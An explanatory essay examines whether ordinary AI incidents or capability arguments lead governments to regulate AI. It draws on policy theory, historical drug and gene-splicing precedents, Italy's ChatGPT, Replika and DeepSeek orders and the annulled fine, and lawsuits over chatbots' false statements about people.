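# Ordinary incidents and capability fears as triggers of AI regulation

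## The claim, its terms and its roots in policy research

Governments regulate artificial intelligence by applying existing laws to AI products and by passing new ones. Many people who follow AI policy believe that both usually begin with an ordinary incident, a real event in which an AI product caused or exposed a familiar kind of harm, such as a data leak, defamation, fraud or injury. They think capability arguments seldom move officials to act. These arguments base the case for regulation on what AI systems can do or could soon do, rather than on harm already done.

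The usual illustration comes from the spring of 2023. Italy's data protection authority halted ChatGPT in the country within days of a data leak at OpenAI, its maker. In the same months, researchers and executives signed two widely reported open letters, neither of which led to an order against any product. One called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the other placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

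The contrast is real, but the two cases differ in what regulators had the power to do. The Italian authority enforces a law that defines its powers over personal data, so it had grounds to act on a leak. The signatories wanted something that no European or American regulator clearly had the power to order. Some of the difference in outcome therefore comes from existing law, and we can learn little from it about whether officials find arguments about catastrophe persuasive.

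The belief that incidents lead to AI regulation is older than ChatGPT. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, wrote that high-profile incidents of algorithmic discrimination, opacity and surveillance "have driven policy shifts". They pointed to the pushback against an algorithm used in British visa selection, and to American laws that regulate AI in job interviews and require bots to identify themselves. The paper, which is about cooperation between researchers, used these as illustrations and did not test the link. Bracy (2026), in *AI risks are here*, reported on a panel at a professional conference in Dublin that discussed which "shock event" might push governments to act. Gill Whitehead, a visiting policy fellow at Oxford, predicted there that if AI companies lag in reducing risks to children, "more incidents will lead to more regulation". Simon MacDougall, who framed the discussion,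 warned that the biggest event is not always the one that produces new rules.

Scholars of regulation had already made similar claims about other industries. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls it "a commonplace assertion" in the field that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Its examples include Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, the gas leak at Bhopal and slow epidemics. Such a broad category is a problem because one can find some crisis in the years before almost any law.

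### Three versions of the claim

"Incidents drive regulation" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

The timing version of the claim is the most modest. Officials may have wanted to act for years, perhaps with a draft ready, and an incident determines when they act. The incident is then the trigger, the event or argument without which an authority would not have acted when it did. Evidence that the action was already under way or scheduled would refute this version for a given case. For example, the authority might have opened its investigation before the leak, or the legislature might have passed the bill on a date it had fixed before the accident.

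According to the content version, the incident also shapes the rule's content, so a leak leads to a rule about data security and a cloned voice leads to one about voice cloning. Comparing drafts from before and after the incident tests this. If the main provisions were already in the earlier draft, or if they deal with problems that the incident did not involve, the content version fails even where the timing version holds.

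The necessity version holds that authorities don't regulate AI without a prior incident. One counterexample would refute it, namely a rule that an authority adopted because of a capability argument, before any harm of the relevant kind. Defenders can always look for an earlier incident and call it the real cause. To keep the claim testable, an incident should count only if it involved the kind of harm the rule addresses and if officials' statements or the timing of their actions suggest that it influenced them.

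None of these versions of the claim implies that an incident is enough to trigger regulation. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) coded 480 AI incidents from 2020 to 2026 against nine provisions drawn from the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection regulation and a voluntary American risk framework, and found that the same incidents tend to escape several frameworks at once. This is partly to be expected, since the AI Act entered into force only in August 2024. Still, studying only the incidents that regulators acted on makes the link between incidents and regulation look much stronger than it is.

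### Kinds of action and kinds of incident

"Regulation" also covers several kinds of action that need to be distinguished. An investigation commits an authority to asking questions, which takes few resources and can start within days of a news story. An order or fine under existing law requires a breach, or at least a suspected one. A new statute requires a legislative majority. A new institution, such as a safety institute or an expert committee, requires a budget and a mandate, and may have no power to compel anyone.

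The split matters because investigations, orders and fines all depend on a legal hook, the existing law that gives an authority the power to act on an event. Most such laws are designed to apply only after a breach, so it is close to a truism that fines follow incidents. It is still informative to see which incidents draw a fine and how courts treat it. Statutes and institutions are a harder test of the claim because legislators and ministers can act on an argument alone.

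A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A frontier incident is a real event in which such a model did something relevant to catastrophic risk, such as breaking into an outside system without being told to. The event counts even if it caused little or no harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In AI policy, a warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to alarm governments while there is still time to act. People in the field disagree about whether oversight should wait for one.

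Definitions like these determine which incidents an authority hears about. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, covers cases where AI systems caused or nearly caused real-world harm, while recent regulation tends to define narrower categories tied to harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives two of these categories: the "serious incidents" of the EU AI Act and the "critical safety incidents" of SB 53, California's law on frontier models. Each has a reporting threshold, the level of harm or danger at which a developer must legally notify the authorities. If legislators set the threshold at harm that has already happened, developers don't have to report near misses, and a regulator may learn of them from the news or not at all.

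### Streams, windows and sudden jumps

Political scientists have spent forty years studying why governments suddenly act on problems they had long ignored. The most widely used account comes from a 1984 book by John Kingdon. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, Kingdon described three streams that flow largely independently. The problem stream holds the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream holds the ideas and solutions that people inside and outside government have worked out, often long before anyone asks for them. The political stream holds the national mood, the party in power and pressure from interest groups.

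Occasionally a problem, a ready solution and political will coincide, and change becomes possible for a short period called a policy window. Kingdon gave a large role to policy entrepreneurs, who invest time, energy and resources in a proposal. When a window opens, they try to present their proposal as the answer to the current problem, but most windows close before anyone succeeds.

Critics complain that researchers apply the framework loosely and define its terms differently from one study to the next. The complaint is understandable, because almost any law can be described in hindsight as a meeting of three streams. The framework still yields one usable expectation about AI. An incident should produce attention and little else if no worked-out proposal is available, and such a proposal may go unused until an incident occurs.

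Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland defined the term precisely enough to study, and in *After Disaster* he compared the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the definition he gave in 1997. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a particular area or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. A fault that a company reports to a regulator in confidence does not meet this last condition, however serious it is, because the public does not learn of it when the regulator does.

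Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get. DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters fail to change the agenda, and that single events tend not to open policy windows, which open more often as experience with a problem accumulates. School shootings in the United States draw wide attention but seldom change policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, by contrast, ended what Birkland counts as a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 followed. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Its effects were hard to see, and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised. If that comparison is any guide, visible damage matters more than the danger of the technology, and a frontier AI incident without victims is less likely to change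 policy than an oil spill.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started with long periods of policy and looked for when it changed. They found that policy in an area stays nearly the same for long periods and then changes sharply, a pattern they named punctuated equilibrium. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, explain it by the scarcity of attention. Communities of specialists handle thousands of issues at once, out of public view, and make small adjustments, while Congress and the president can take up only a few issues at a time. While an issue stays with the specialists, their arrangements reduce pressure for change. Once it moves beyond them, new participants get involved, each move makes the next more likely, and policy can change substantially.

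Baumgartner and colleagues use the example of crime in the United States, where press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on the subject rose together in the late 1960s. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues decline to say which of the three rises was the primary cause. They write that a jump can come from "a mighty blow" or from "relatively minor events that add up over longer periods of time", much as one more grain can bring down a sandpile.

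That complicates the idea of a trigger. The last grain sets the time of the landslide, so it satisfies the timing version of the claim, but it would have done nothing on a flat table. If years of capability arguments are part of the pile, then an incident that seems to have brought about regulation by itself may have depended partly on those arguments for its effect.

### The argument from cars and aircraft

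In *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Giampiero Lupo, a political scientist at Italy's National Research Council, reviewed how accidents had contributed to the regulation of earlier technologies and judged it plausible that AI would follow the same pattern. Part of his reasoning is that accidents expose weak points in complex technologies that had been hidden, sometimes by trade secrets.

The main examples in the argument are cars and aviation. Nuclear power is a further example but has no case study. In the United States, about 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads by 1966. These deaths helped shift safety policy from preventing collisions towards building cars that protect people in a collision. In aviation, an international programme set language standards for pilots and controllers in 2008, after an analysis of seven accidents between 1976 and 2001 in which 1,460 people died.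 Lupo adds two industrial disasters. After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the British government moved offshore safety from its energy department to the Health and Safety Executive, so that the body responsible for production no longer regulated its safety. The 1976 chemical release at Seveso in northern Italy helped bring about the European directive named after the town.

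In two of the four cases, though, the timing looks more like Baumgartner and Jones's slow accumulation than a sudden shock. Road deaths had been climbing for decades, and the language standards came seven years after the last of the accidents that prompted them. In addition, a rule followed in all four cases. Lupo did not look for disasters that led to no rule, or for rules that came before any disaster, so the review can show that accidents sometimes lead to regulation, but not how often they do or whether regulation needs them.

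For AI, Lupo counted the entries in three public databases (430 cases, 2,052 reports and 871 cases) and compared them with 108 ethics guidelines and the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. In the database of 871 cases, the most common issues were reliability (18.6 percent), privacy (17.7 percent) and discrimination (12.2 percent), and the draft addressed all three. Otherwise, the draft matched the incidents only loosely. Autonomous vehicles accounted for 8.7 percent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, one of the highest shares, but were not on the draft's list of high-risk uses. The EU has separate law on vehicle safety, which may fully explain this. Courts and justice systems accounted for 11 incidents, but the list included several judicial uses.

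None of this tests whether incidents caused the draft. Lupo says that he could not assess how far incidents in the government sector had influenced the Commission. He suggests only that publicity about COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending that critics said was racially biased, may have helped to put such tools on the list. He also writes that fear of the new technology set off "a rush towards AI regulation" before anyone had good data on incidents. If this is right, it is evidence against the necessity version, although people could easily cite the paper in support of that version.

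### Two drug laws with a bill already waiting

American drug law offers the best-known precedents, and the sources are good enough to check each version of the claim against them.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients took as tablets or powder. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison better known as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance and sent out 633 shipments. No law required it to test for toxicity. More than 100 people in 15 states died that September and October, 71 adults and 34 children according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

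The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly its whole field force and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. It could seize the product only for misbranding, because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. Ballentine notes that if the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to ensure the recovery.

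A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 already existed. USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)* dates the effort to 1933 and describes it as deadlocked until the deaths. President Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June 1938, less than nine months after the first reports reached the American Medical Association. The timing version fits this well. The content version also fits, at least in part, because the section requiring companies to show a new drug was safe before selling it was added in response to the deaths.

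In 1937 the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, reminded the public that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had killed and blinded people some years before and was still doing so. Those cases had not ended the deadlock. The elixir killed its victims within a few weeks and its maker was easy to identify, which roughly fits Birkland's definition.

Twenty-five years later something similar happened with thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that more than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with defects attributed to it. The United States largely avoided this because Frances Kelsey, the FDA physician handling the application, kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence of safety. But the manufacturer had given more than 2.5 million tablets to doctors, who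 gave them to some 20,000 patients in loosely supervised trials. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with deformities.

Senator Estes Kefauver is a clear example of a policy entrepreneur using an open window. He had been investigating the drug industry and had his own bill. According to *Orphans in the Market*, its aims were government control over the industry and lower prices, and it lacked support in the Senate. In July 1962 Kefauver told the press about thalidomide to revive the bill, which he later said had been losing momentum. Congress passed a heavily revised version that October.

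The content version fits this case less well. Most of the provisions on price competition had been dropped by then. Some of the new provisions responded directly to what had happened, such as tighter control of drug trials and a duty to obtain patients' informed consent. But the amendments are famous for requiring proof that a drug works, and thalidomide did work as a sedative. Its problem was safety, which the 1938 act already covered. FDA's *Part III*, a chapter of the agency's own history, traces the amendments in large part to Kefauver's hearings, so the demand for proof of efficacy probably came from the reformers' existing agenda and passed with help from the disaster. The same history describes thalidomide as a disaster "narrowly averted" in the United States, and Congress was legislating mostly in response to harm to children in other countries.

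In both episodes a bill was waiting. Neither can tell us what a disaster does when nobody has drafted anything.

### Recombinant DNA and rules before harm

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one species into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg planned work with genes from a virus that causes tumours. He postponed his next experiments after a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to stop certain work until an international conference had assessed the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that all researchers observed this voluntary moratorium, though many protested.

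The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, with about 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists. Most participants agreed that the research should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued those rules in July 1976. The rules assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks and showers on exit, and a level of biological containment. For the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

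Nobody was known to have been harmed by recombinant DNA research when the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* was written. The statement refers to "potential biohazards" and notes that the techniques had no practical application yet. The argument was entirely about capability, and it led to rules that scientists had to follow, so the necessity version of the claim is false as a universal statement.

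It is less clear how much more the case shows. The people asking for restraint were the researchers whose own work it would limit. The NIH paid for the vast majority of that work and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines, so it needed no new legal power. It did set up a new institution, an advisory committee on recombinant DNA. Members of Congress proposed legal controls during the 1970s, but none of the federal bills became law, so the episode is consistent with the narrower claim that legislatures do not pass statutes without an incident. Within a few years experience had shown that the dangers were minimal, as many scientists had expected, and the guidelines included a procedure for amending them in light of that experience.

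## Data leaks and the privacy authorities

Italy's order against ChatGPT began with a bug in free software. OpenAI kept user information in Redis, a program that holds data in fast memory, and its servers reached that memory through a shared pool of connections. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, a server would sometimes cancel a request after sending it but before collecting the reply. The reply then stayed in the connection, where the next request could pick it up. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover data was of the type the next request expected, the server accepted it as valid, and a user could receive someone else's data. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March 2023, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests.

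Some users then saw the titles of strangers' conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. For nine hours, some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, could also see another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. OpenAI said 1.2 percent of the subscribers active in that window were exposed in this way, but believed that very few had their data actually shown to someone else. It fixed the bug the same day.

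This was a minor data breach, but it met one requirement of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because the Italian authority learned of it from the press at the same time as the public.

### The emergency order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a contract. It must tell people what it does with their data, keep the data accurate and build these protections into its products. It must also report most breaches to the responsible authority within 72 hours. An authority that finds a likely violation can restrict the use of the data before finishing its investigation.

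The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, used that power on 30 March 2023, acting alone under a rule for urgent cases. The full board ratified the order on 8 April. The order does not mention the leak, although many accounts list it among the grounds. It also does not cite the GDPR's articles on security or reporting breaches. The Garante (2023) took note of "numerous media reports on the operation of the ChatGPT service" and set out four faults. OpenAI gave no information to the people whose data it collected. It had no appropriate legal basis for using personal data to train its algorithms. ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes wrong. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms reserved the service for people of 13 and over.

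The leak does appear in the press release, which Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023) reproduces in English, and the news coverage followed the release. D'Emilio and O'Brien's Associated Press report, *Italy temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2023), said Italy was acting "in the wake of a data breach". Liguori and Foco's *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (2023) gives two causes for the inquiry, the leak and months of wide media coverage of ChatGPT. In its later decision to fine the company, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante wrote that it had opened the inquiry after press reports of the bug that caused the leak.

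Most likely, the leak made officials look at ChatGPT, and they then found problems unrelated to it. All four faults dated from the launch on 30 November 2022 or earlier. The authority had not acted on them for four months, then did so within ten days of the leak. That supports the timing version of the claim, though not conclusively, because ChatGPT was also growing quickly. By March it had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, and a regulator might soon have taken an interest anyway.

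### What OpenAI had to change

OpenAI blocked access from Italy and asked for a meeting, which took place by video on 5 April. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, and OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April for the service to return.

Most of the seven concerned training. OpenAI had to publish a notice, addressed to everyone whose data it had collected, explaining how it used personal data to train its models. It had to let people object to that use and correct or erase false statements about themselves. It also had to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely instead on either consent or "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without asking if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The seventh condition was an age gate. The two with later deadlines were a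 plan for real age verification and a publicity campaign in the Italian media.

None of the nine conditions dealt with security, and the authority could have set the same ones if the bug had never happened. The claim that incidents shape the content of regulation therefore fails in this case.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the seven requirements. It chose legitimate interest as its legal basis for training, gave European users a form for objecting and asked new users for their date of birth. It promised less on accuracy, saying that it would keep looking into how to correct false statements and that people could meanwhile write to it or fill in the form. The Garante announced the same day that ChatGPT was available in Italy again, as Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) records.

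The block had lasted about four weeks and was probably the most effective part of the case. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary otherwise pessimistic about European enforcement, credits the block with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used, and notes that no fine was needed to get them.

### Fifteen million euros, of which 2 percent for the leak

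The investigation continued after the service returned. The authority sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024, adopted its decision on 2 November and announced it on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023, and required it to pay for a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

The decision divides the sum into three parts. The largest, €9 million, was for the missing legal basis, the poor information given to users and others, and the lack of age checks. Another €5.68 million was for how OpenAI handled the publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023. OpenAI had placed an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in one newspaper and bought space in two, without agreeing the content with the Garante as the order required. The remaining €320,000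 was for failing to report the leak to the Garante, and no part of the sum was for the leak itself.

OpenAI had reported the leak to the Irish Data Protection Commission on 23 March 2023. It was about to set up an Irish subsidiary and assumed that the Commission would inform the other national authorities. The Garante replied that Ireland had no authority over OpenAI at that date. It still rated the violation as minor, because the leak had potentially affected only 440 people in Italy, the data was of an ordinary kind and OpenAI had fixed the fault quickly. It rated the faults in the product as serious, since the training data could include information about anyone in Italy who appeared on the public web.

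The two sides disagreed most about the launch. OpenAI said that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview, had not expected it to become a mass consumer service, and became subject to the GDPR only once Europeans took it up. It produced an assessment that named a legal basis for training, but the first draft was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch. The Garante answered that a company must identify its legal basis before it uses the data, and that waiting to see whether a product succeeds is itself negligent. OpenAI also said that it had received no complaints from users between November and March. That may well be true, and it helps to show that little of the case rested on harm to anyone. A company can break the GDPR by building a product in the wrong way, even if no one is harmed.

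### The one-stop shop

No court has decided who was right, because the appeal turned on which country was entitled to judge OpenAI.

The GDPR applies across the EU, but each member state has its own authority to enforce it. A company active in many countries could therefore face dozens of investigations into the same conduct, with different results. The regulation's "one-stop shop" rule is meant to prevent this. If a company has its main or only European establishment in one member state, that state's authority leads on the company's cross-border activity. The lead authority must cooperate with the others, which can comment and object but can't normally punish the company on their own. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, and every national authority can act against it on its own territory.

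OpenAI was in that second position when ChatGPT launched and when Italy blocked it. The company incorporated OpenAI Ireland on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak. On 15 February 2024 the Irish commission formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment. Italy had brought its charges three weeks earlier and imposed the fine almost nine months later.

The GDPR does not expressly cover a company that acquires an establishment halfway through a case. The European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the national authorities, advised in a 2019 opinion that any pending case should move to the new lead authority, as long as nobody had yet made a final decision.

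The Garante argued that this applied only to ongoing violations. It said the failures to report a leak in March 2023 and to have a legal basis at launch had ended before Ireland had any role, and that the law in force at the time should govern them. It had therefore sent Ireland the charge about ChatGPT's inaccurate output, a violation it regarded as continuing, and kept the other charges.

Judge Damiana Colla of the Court of Rome rejected the argument on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). She reasoned that the board had written that the question arises "mainly" with continuing violations, not only with them. It arises more with these because they last long enough for a company to move while they are under way. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an explanation by an Italian law firm, adds that if jurisdiction depended on the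 type of violation, a court would have to examine the merits to learn who was allowed to examine them. It also explains that the law had not changed between 2023 and 2024 but OpenAI's circumstances had, and the board's opinion covered such a change. The Italian case had begun lawfully, but it should have gone to Dublin in February 2024.

The court annulled the whole decision on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and did not consider the other nine. OpenAI had not paid the fine, which the court had suspended in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. The final judgment cancelled the guarantee. The Garante says in a notice that it has temporarily removed the decision from its website.

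Lawyers disagree about what happens to the charges. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish commission to take them up. Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, two data protection lawyers whose analysis appears in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), doubt that it can. The court held that Italy had lost its authority, but not that Ireland had gained any over events before February 2024. The deadline for reporting the leak fell a day before OpenAI Ireland existed. If they are right, no European authority can now judge the launch of ChatGPT, and any foreign company could do the same by launching first and then establishing itself in a country of its choice before a final decision. The law is unsettled. The judgment comes from a single judge at first instance, and in June 2026 an appeal to Italy's highest court was still possible.

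Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened inquiries into ChatGPT in 2023, some of them after complaints about false output, and the European Data Protection Board set up a task force. The Cross-Border Data Forum found that none of these authorities had published a final decision on the launch period by March 2026. But Canadian regulators concluded in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start, as PPC Land (2026) reports.

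The judgment did not affect the emergency order of 2023. OpenAI had no European establishment then, so Italy was entitled to act. Even where a lead authority exists, the GDPR lets other national authorities take urgent provisional measures. An incident can therefore still get a product blocked in Italy within days, though it is much less likely to get the company punished there.

### The same leak in South Korea and Japan

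South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took much narrower action over the same bug. In July 2023 it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for failing to report the leak within 24 hours of discovering it. The leak had exposed the data of 687 people in South Korea, more than in Italy. The commission did not find that OpenAI had neglected the protections normally expected of a company. It recommended improvements in how OpenAI handled personal data but did not block the service.

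The Italian authority's fine for the equivalent failure was €320,000, more than a hundred times the South Korean one. South Korean law set a modest administrative penalty for late reporting, whereas fines under the GDPR take a company's worldwide turnover into account. The size of the leak cannot explain the difference between the fines.

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission issued OpenAI a warning in June 2023 that had little to do with the leak. It told the company not to collect sensitive data, such as medical histories, without people's consent, and to explain in Japanese what it used personal data for. The commission's concerns were close to those of the Italian authority, but its response was far milder. It imposed no penalty, and Japanese law at the time did not allow it to levy European-style administrative fines. The United States has no general federal data protection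 law, and the Federal Trade Commission relied on consumer protection law when it demanded information from OpenAI that summer.

These authorities were examining the same company in the same few months. Their responses differed more because of the legal grounds each had for acting than because of the incident. Someone who knew about the bug but not the national laws could not have predicted which authority would halt the product.

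### Replika, blocked without a leak

On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before it acted on ChatGPT, the Garante blocked Replika, a "virtual friend" chatbot made by the San Francisco company Luka. The authority cited press reports and its own tests of the app. It was worried about children and emotionally fragile adults. App store reviewers had complained of sexually inappropriate content, and the app did nothing to stop a child from signing up.

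There had been no leak or other single dated event. The harm was familiar, so the case fits the broader idea that ordinary harms move regulators more than catastrophic ones, but not the idea that regulators need an incident.

Replika also helps show what the leak contributed to the ChatGPT case. The Garante used the same emergency power against Luka that it later used against OpenAI. In both orders, it extended the restriction to every user in Italy because no mechanism checked ages and because of the violations as a whole. By the end of March, the authority had a tested procedure and a recent precedent, and ChatGPT had the same defect on a much larger scale. I estimate that the leak brought the ChatGPT order forward by some weeks or months, though this can't be tested.

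More than two years later, in the spring of 2025, the authority fined Luka €5 million for processing personal data without a legal basis, giving an inadequate privacy notice and failing to check users' ages. It opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

### DeepSeek and the question of China

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that topped the app-store charts within days. On 28 January the Garante asked the companies behind it what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it on servers in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority considered the answer wholly inadequate and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited their refusal to accept that European law applied and the risk to the data of a large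 number of people. DeepSeek had no lead authority in Europe, so Italy could act alone, as it had with OpenAI in 2023.

South Korea's commission also began by asking questions. In February DeepSeek conceded that it had paid too little attention to South Korean law, and it suspended new downloads on the commission's advice, though existing users could keep using the app. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included the text people typed into the chatbot, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud business in the same group as TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek made changes, and downloads resumed at the end of that month. Italy's restriction was still in place in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, which attributed it to the company's failure to engage with the GDPR.

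Worries about China clearly played some part. The Italian authority asked about Chinese servers in its first letter, and several South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their own computers for security reasons. In their formal actions, though, the privacy authorities addressed these worries by examining where personal data goes and who can obtain it there, which privacy law already regulates for everyone.

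Nationality does not seem to have been decisive in Italy, since the Garante had already blocked two American products on similar grounds. South Korea's motives are less clear. OpenAI received a token fine for reporting an actual leak late, while DeepSeek had to leave the app stores over its data practices. Suspicion of China could explain the difference, but so could the seriousness of DeepSeek's conduct. The company had admitted that it was not complying, and the commission later found that it had sent data abroad without users' consent, which is more serious than a late report. The public record doesn't show whether one or both explanations applied.

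The sudden popularity of a product set off both DeepSeek cases. The Irish commission has acted even earlier. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause a plan to train language models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, before training on those posts had begun. Meta went ahead only in May 2025, with clearer notices and a better way to object. In August 2024 the commission went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot, Grok, on European users' posts, and X agreed to stop for good.

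## False statements about real people

Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT cited false statements about people as one of four faults, though no particular victim had prompted it. Victims have since come forward in several countries. Chatbots and AI search summaries have described a Norwegian father as the murderer of his sons, an American activist as a rapist, and a solar company as the target of a government lawsuit that did not exist. Such accusations have so far led to a string of lawsuits but hardly any regulation, although people who say that incidents drive AI regulation often list defamation next to data leaks.

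### Why chatbots invent facts

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict which word is likely to come next, and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by an Austrian privacy group, attributes invented stories, which the industry calls hallucinations, to this method. Unless the model is connected to a search engine, it does not look anything up, and a plausible false sentence can be as likely as a true one. The training text repeats the main facts about a famous politician thousands of times, so the likely words are usually right. For someone who appears in only a few documents, the model relies on patterns from similar texts. A question about a person's crimes makes text about crimes more likely, whether or not the person committed any.

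A chatbot can mix false statements about a person with true ones. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. It also correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, which made the story easier to believe.

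Connecting a model to a search engine helps, but it allows a different mistake. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, draw on web pages. If the model confuses two companies, it can attach a real accusation to the wrong one.

### Two laws, one without a regulator

Defamation law deals with false statements that damage a reputation. According to *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware court ruling, a plaintiff there must allege that the statement was defamatory, referred to the plaintiff, reached a third party who would understand its damaging meaning, and caused injury. American law also requires some degree of fault by the defendant. Private individuals often have to prove negligence, while public figures must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that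 the defendant bore ill will.

If the defendant is a company, a public figure must prove that state of mind in the people responsible for the publication. This rule is hard to apply to a chatbot, since no employee reads its output before the user does.

Defamation law also has no regulator, so the injured person has to find a lawyer and sue. Even a shocking invented accusation gives no American agency the power to act under this law, and officials who want to respond need a different legal basis.

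In Europe, people can complain to a regulator under the GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate. They don't have to show that anyone else saw the statement, that the company knew it was false, or that it did any damage. On paper, this makes a complaint a much better route to official action.

### From Brian Hood to Mark Walters

The first widely reported dispute was in Australia. Search Engine Journal reports that in 2023 Brian Hood, a mayor in the state of Victoria, threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. Hood had helped to expose the bribery. The threat does not seem to have led to a lawsuit or action by an Australian regulator.

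Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun rights advocate, did sue OpenAI that year, apparently the first defamation suit over a chatbot's output. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint that had nothing to do with Walters, and it replied that the complaint accused Walters of embezzlement. Riehl then asked for news reports about the case. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, ChatGPT answered that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the complaint was filed. Riehl soon realised that the accusation was false.

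Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports. Cason found that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI repeatedly warned users about errors. She also found that Walters was a public figure and could not prove actual malice. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could hallucinate. Cason required evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false, and Walters had none. She also found problems with his claim for damages.

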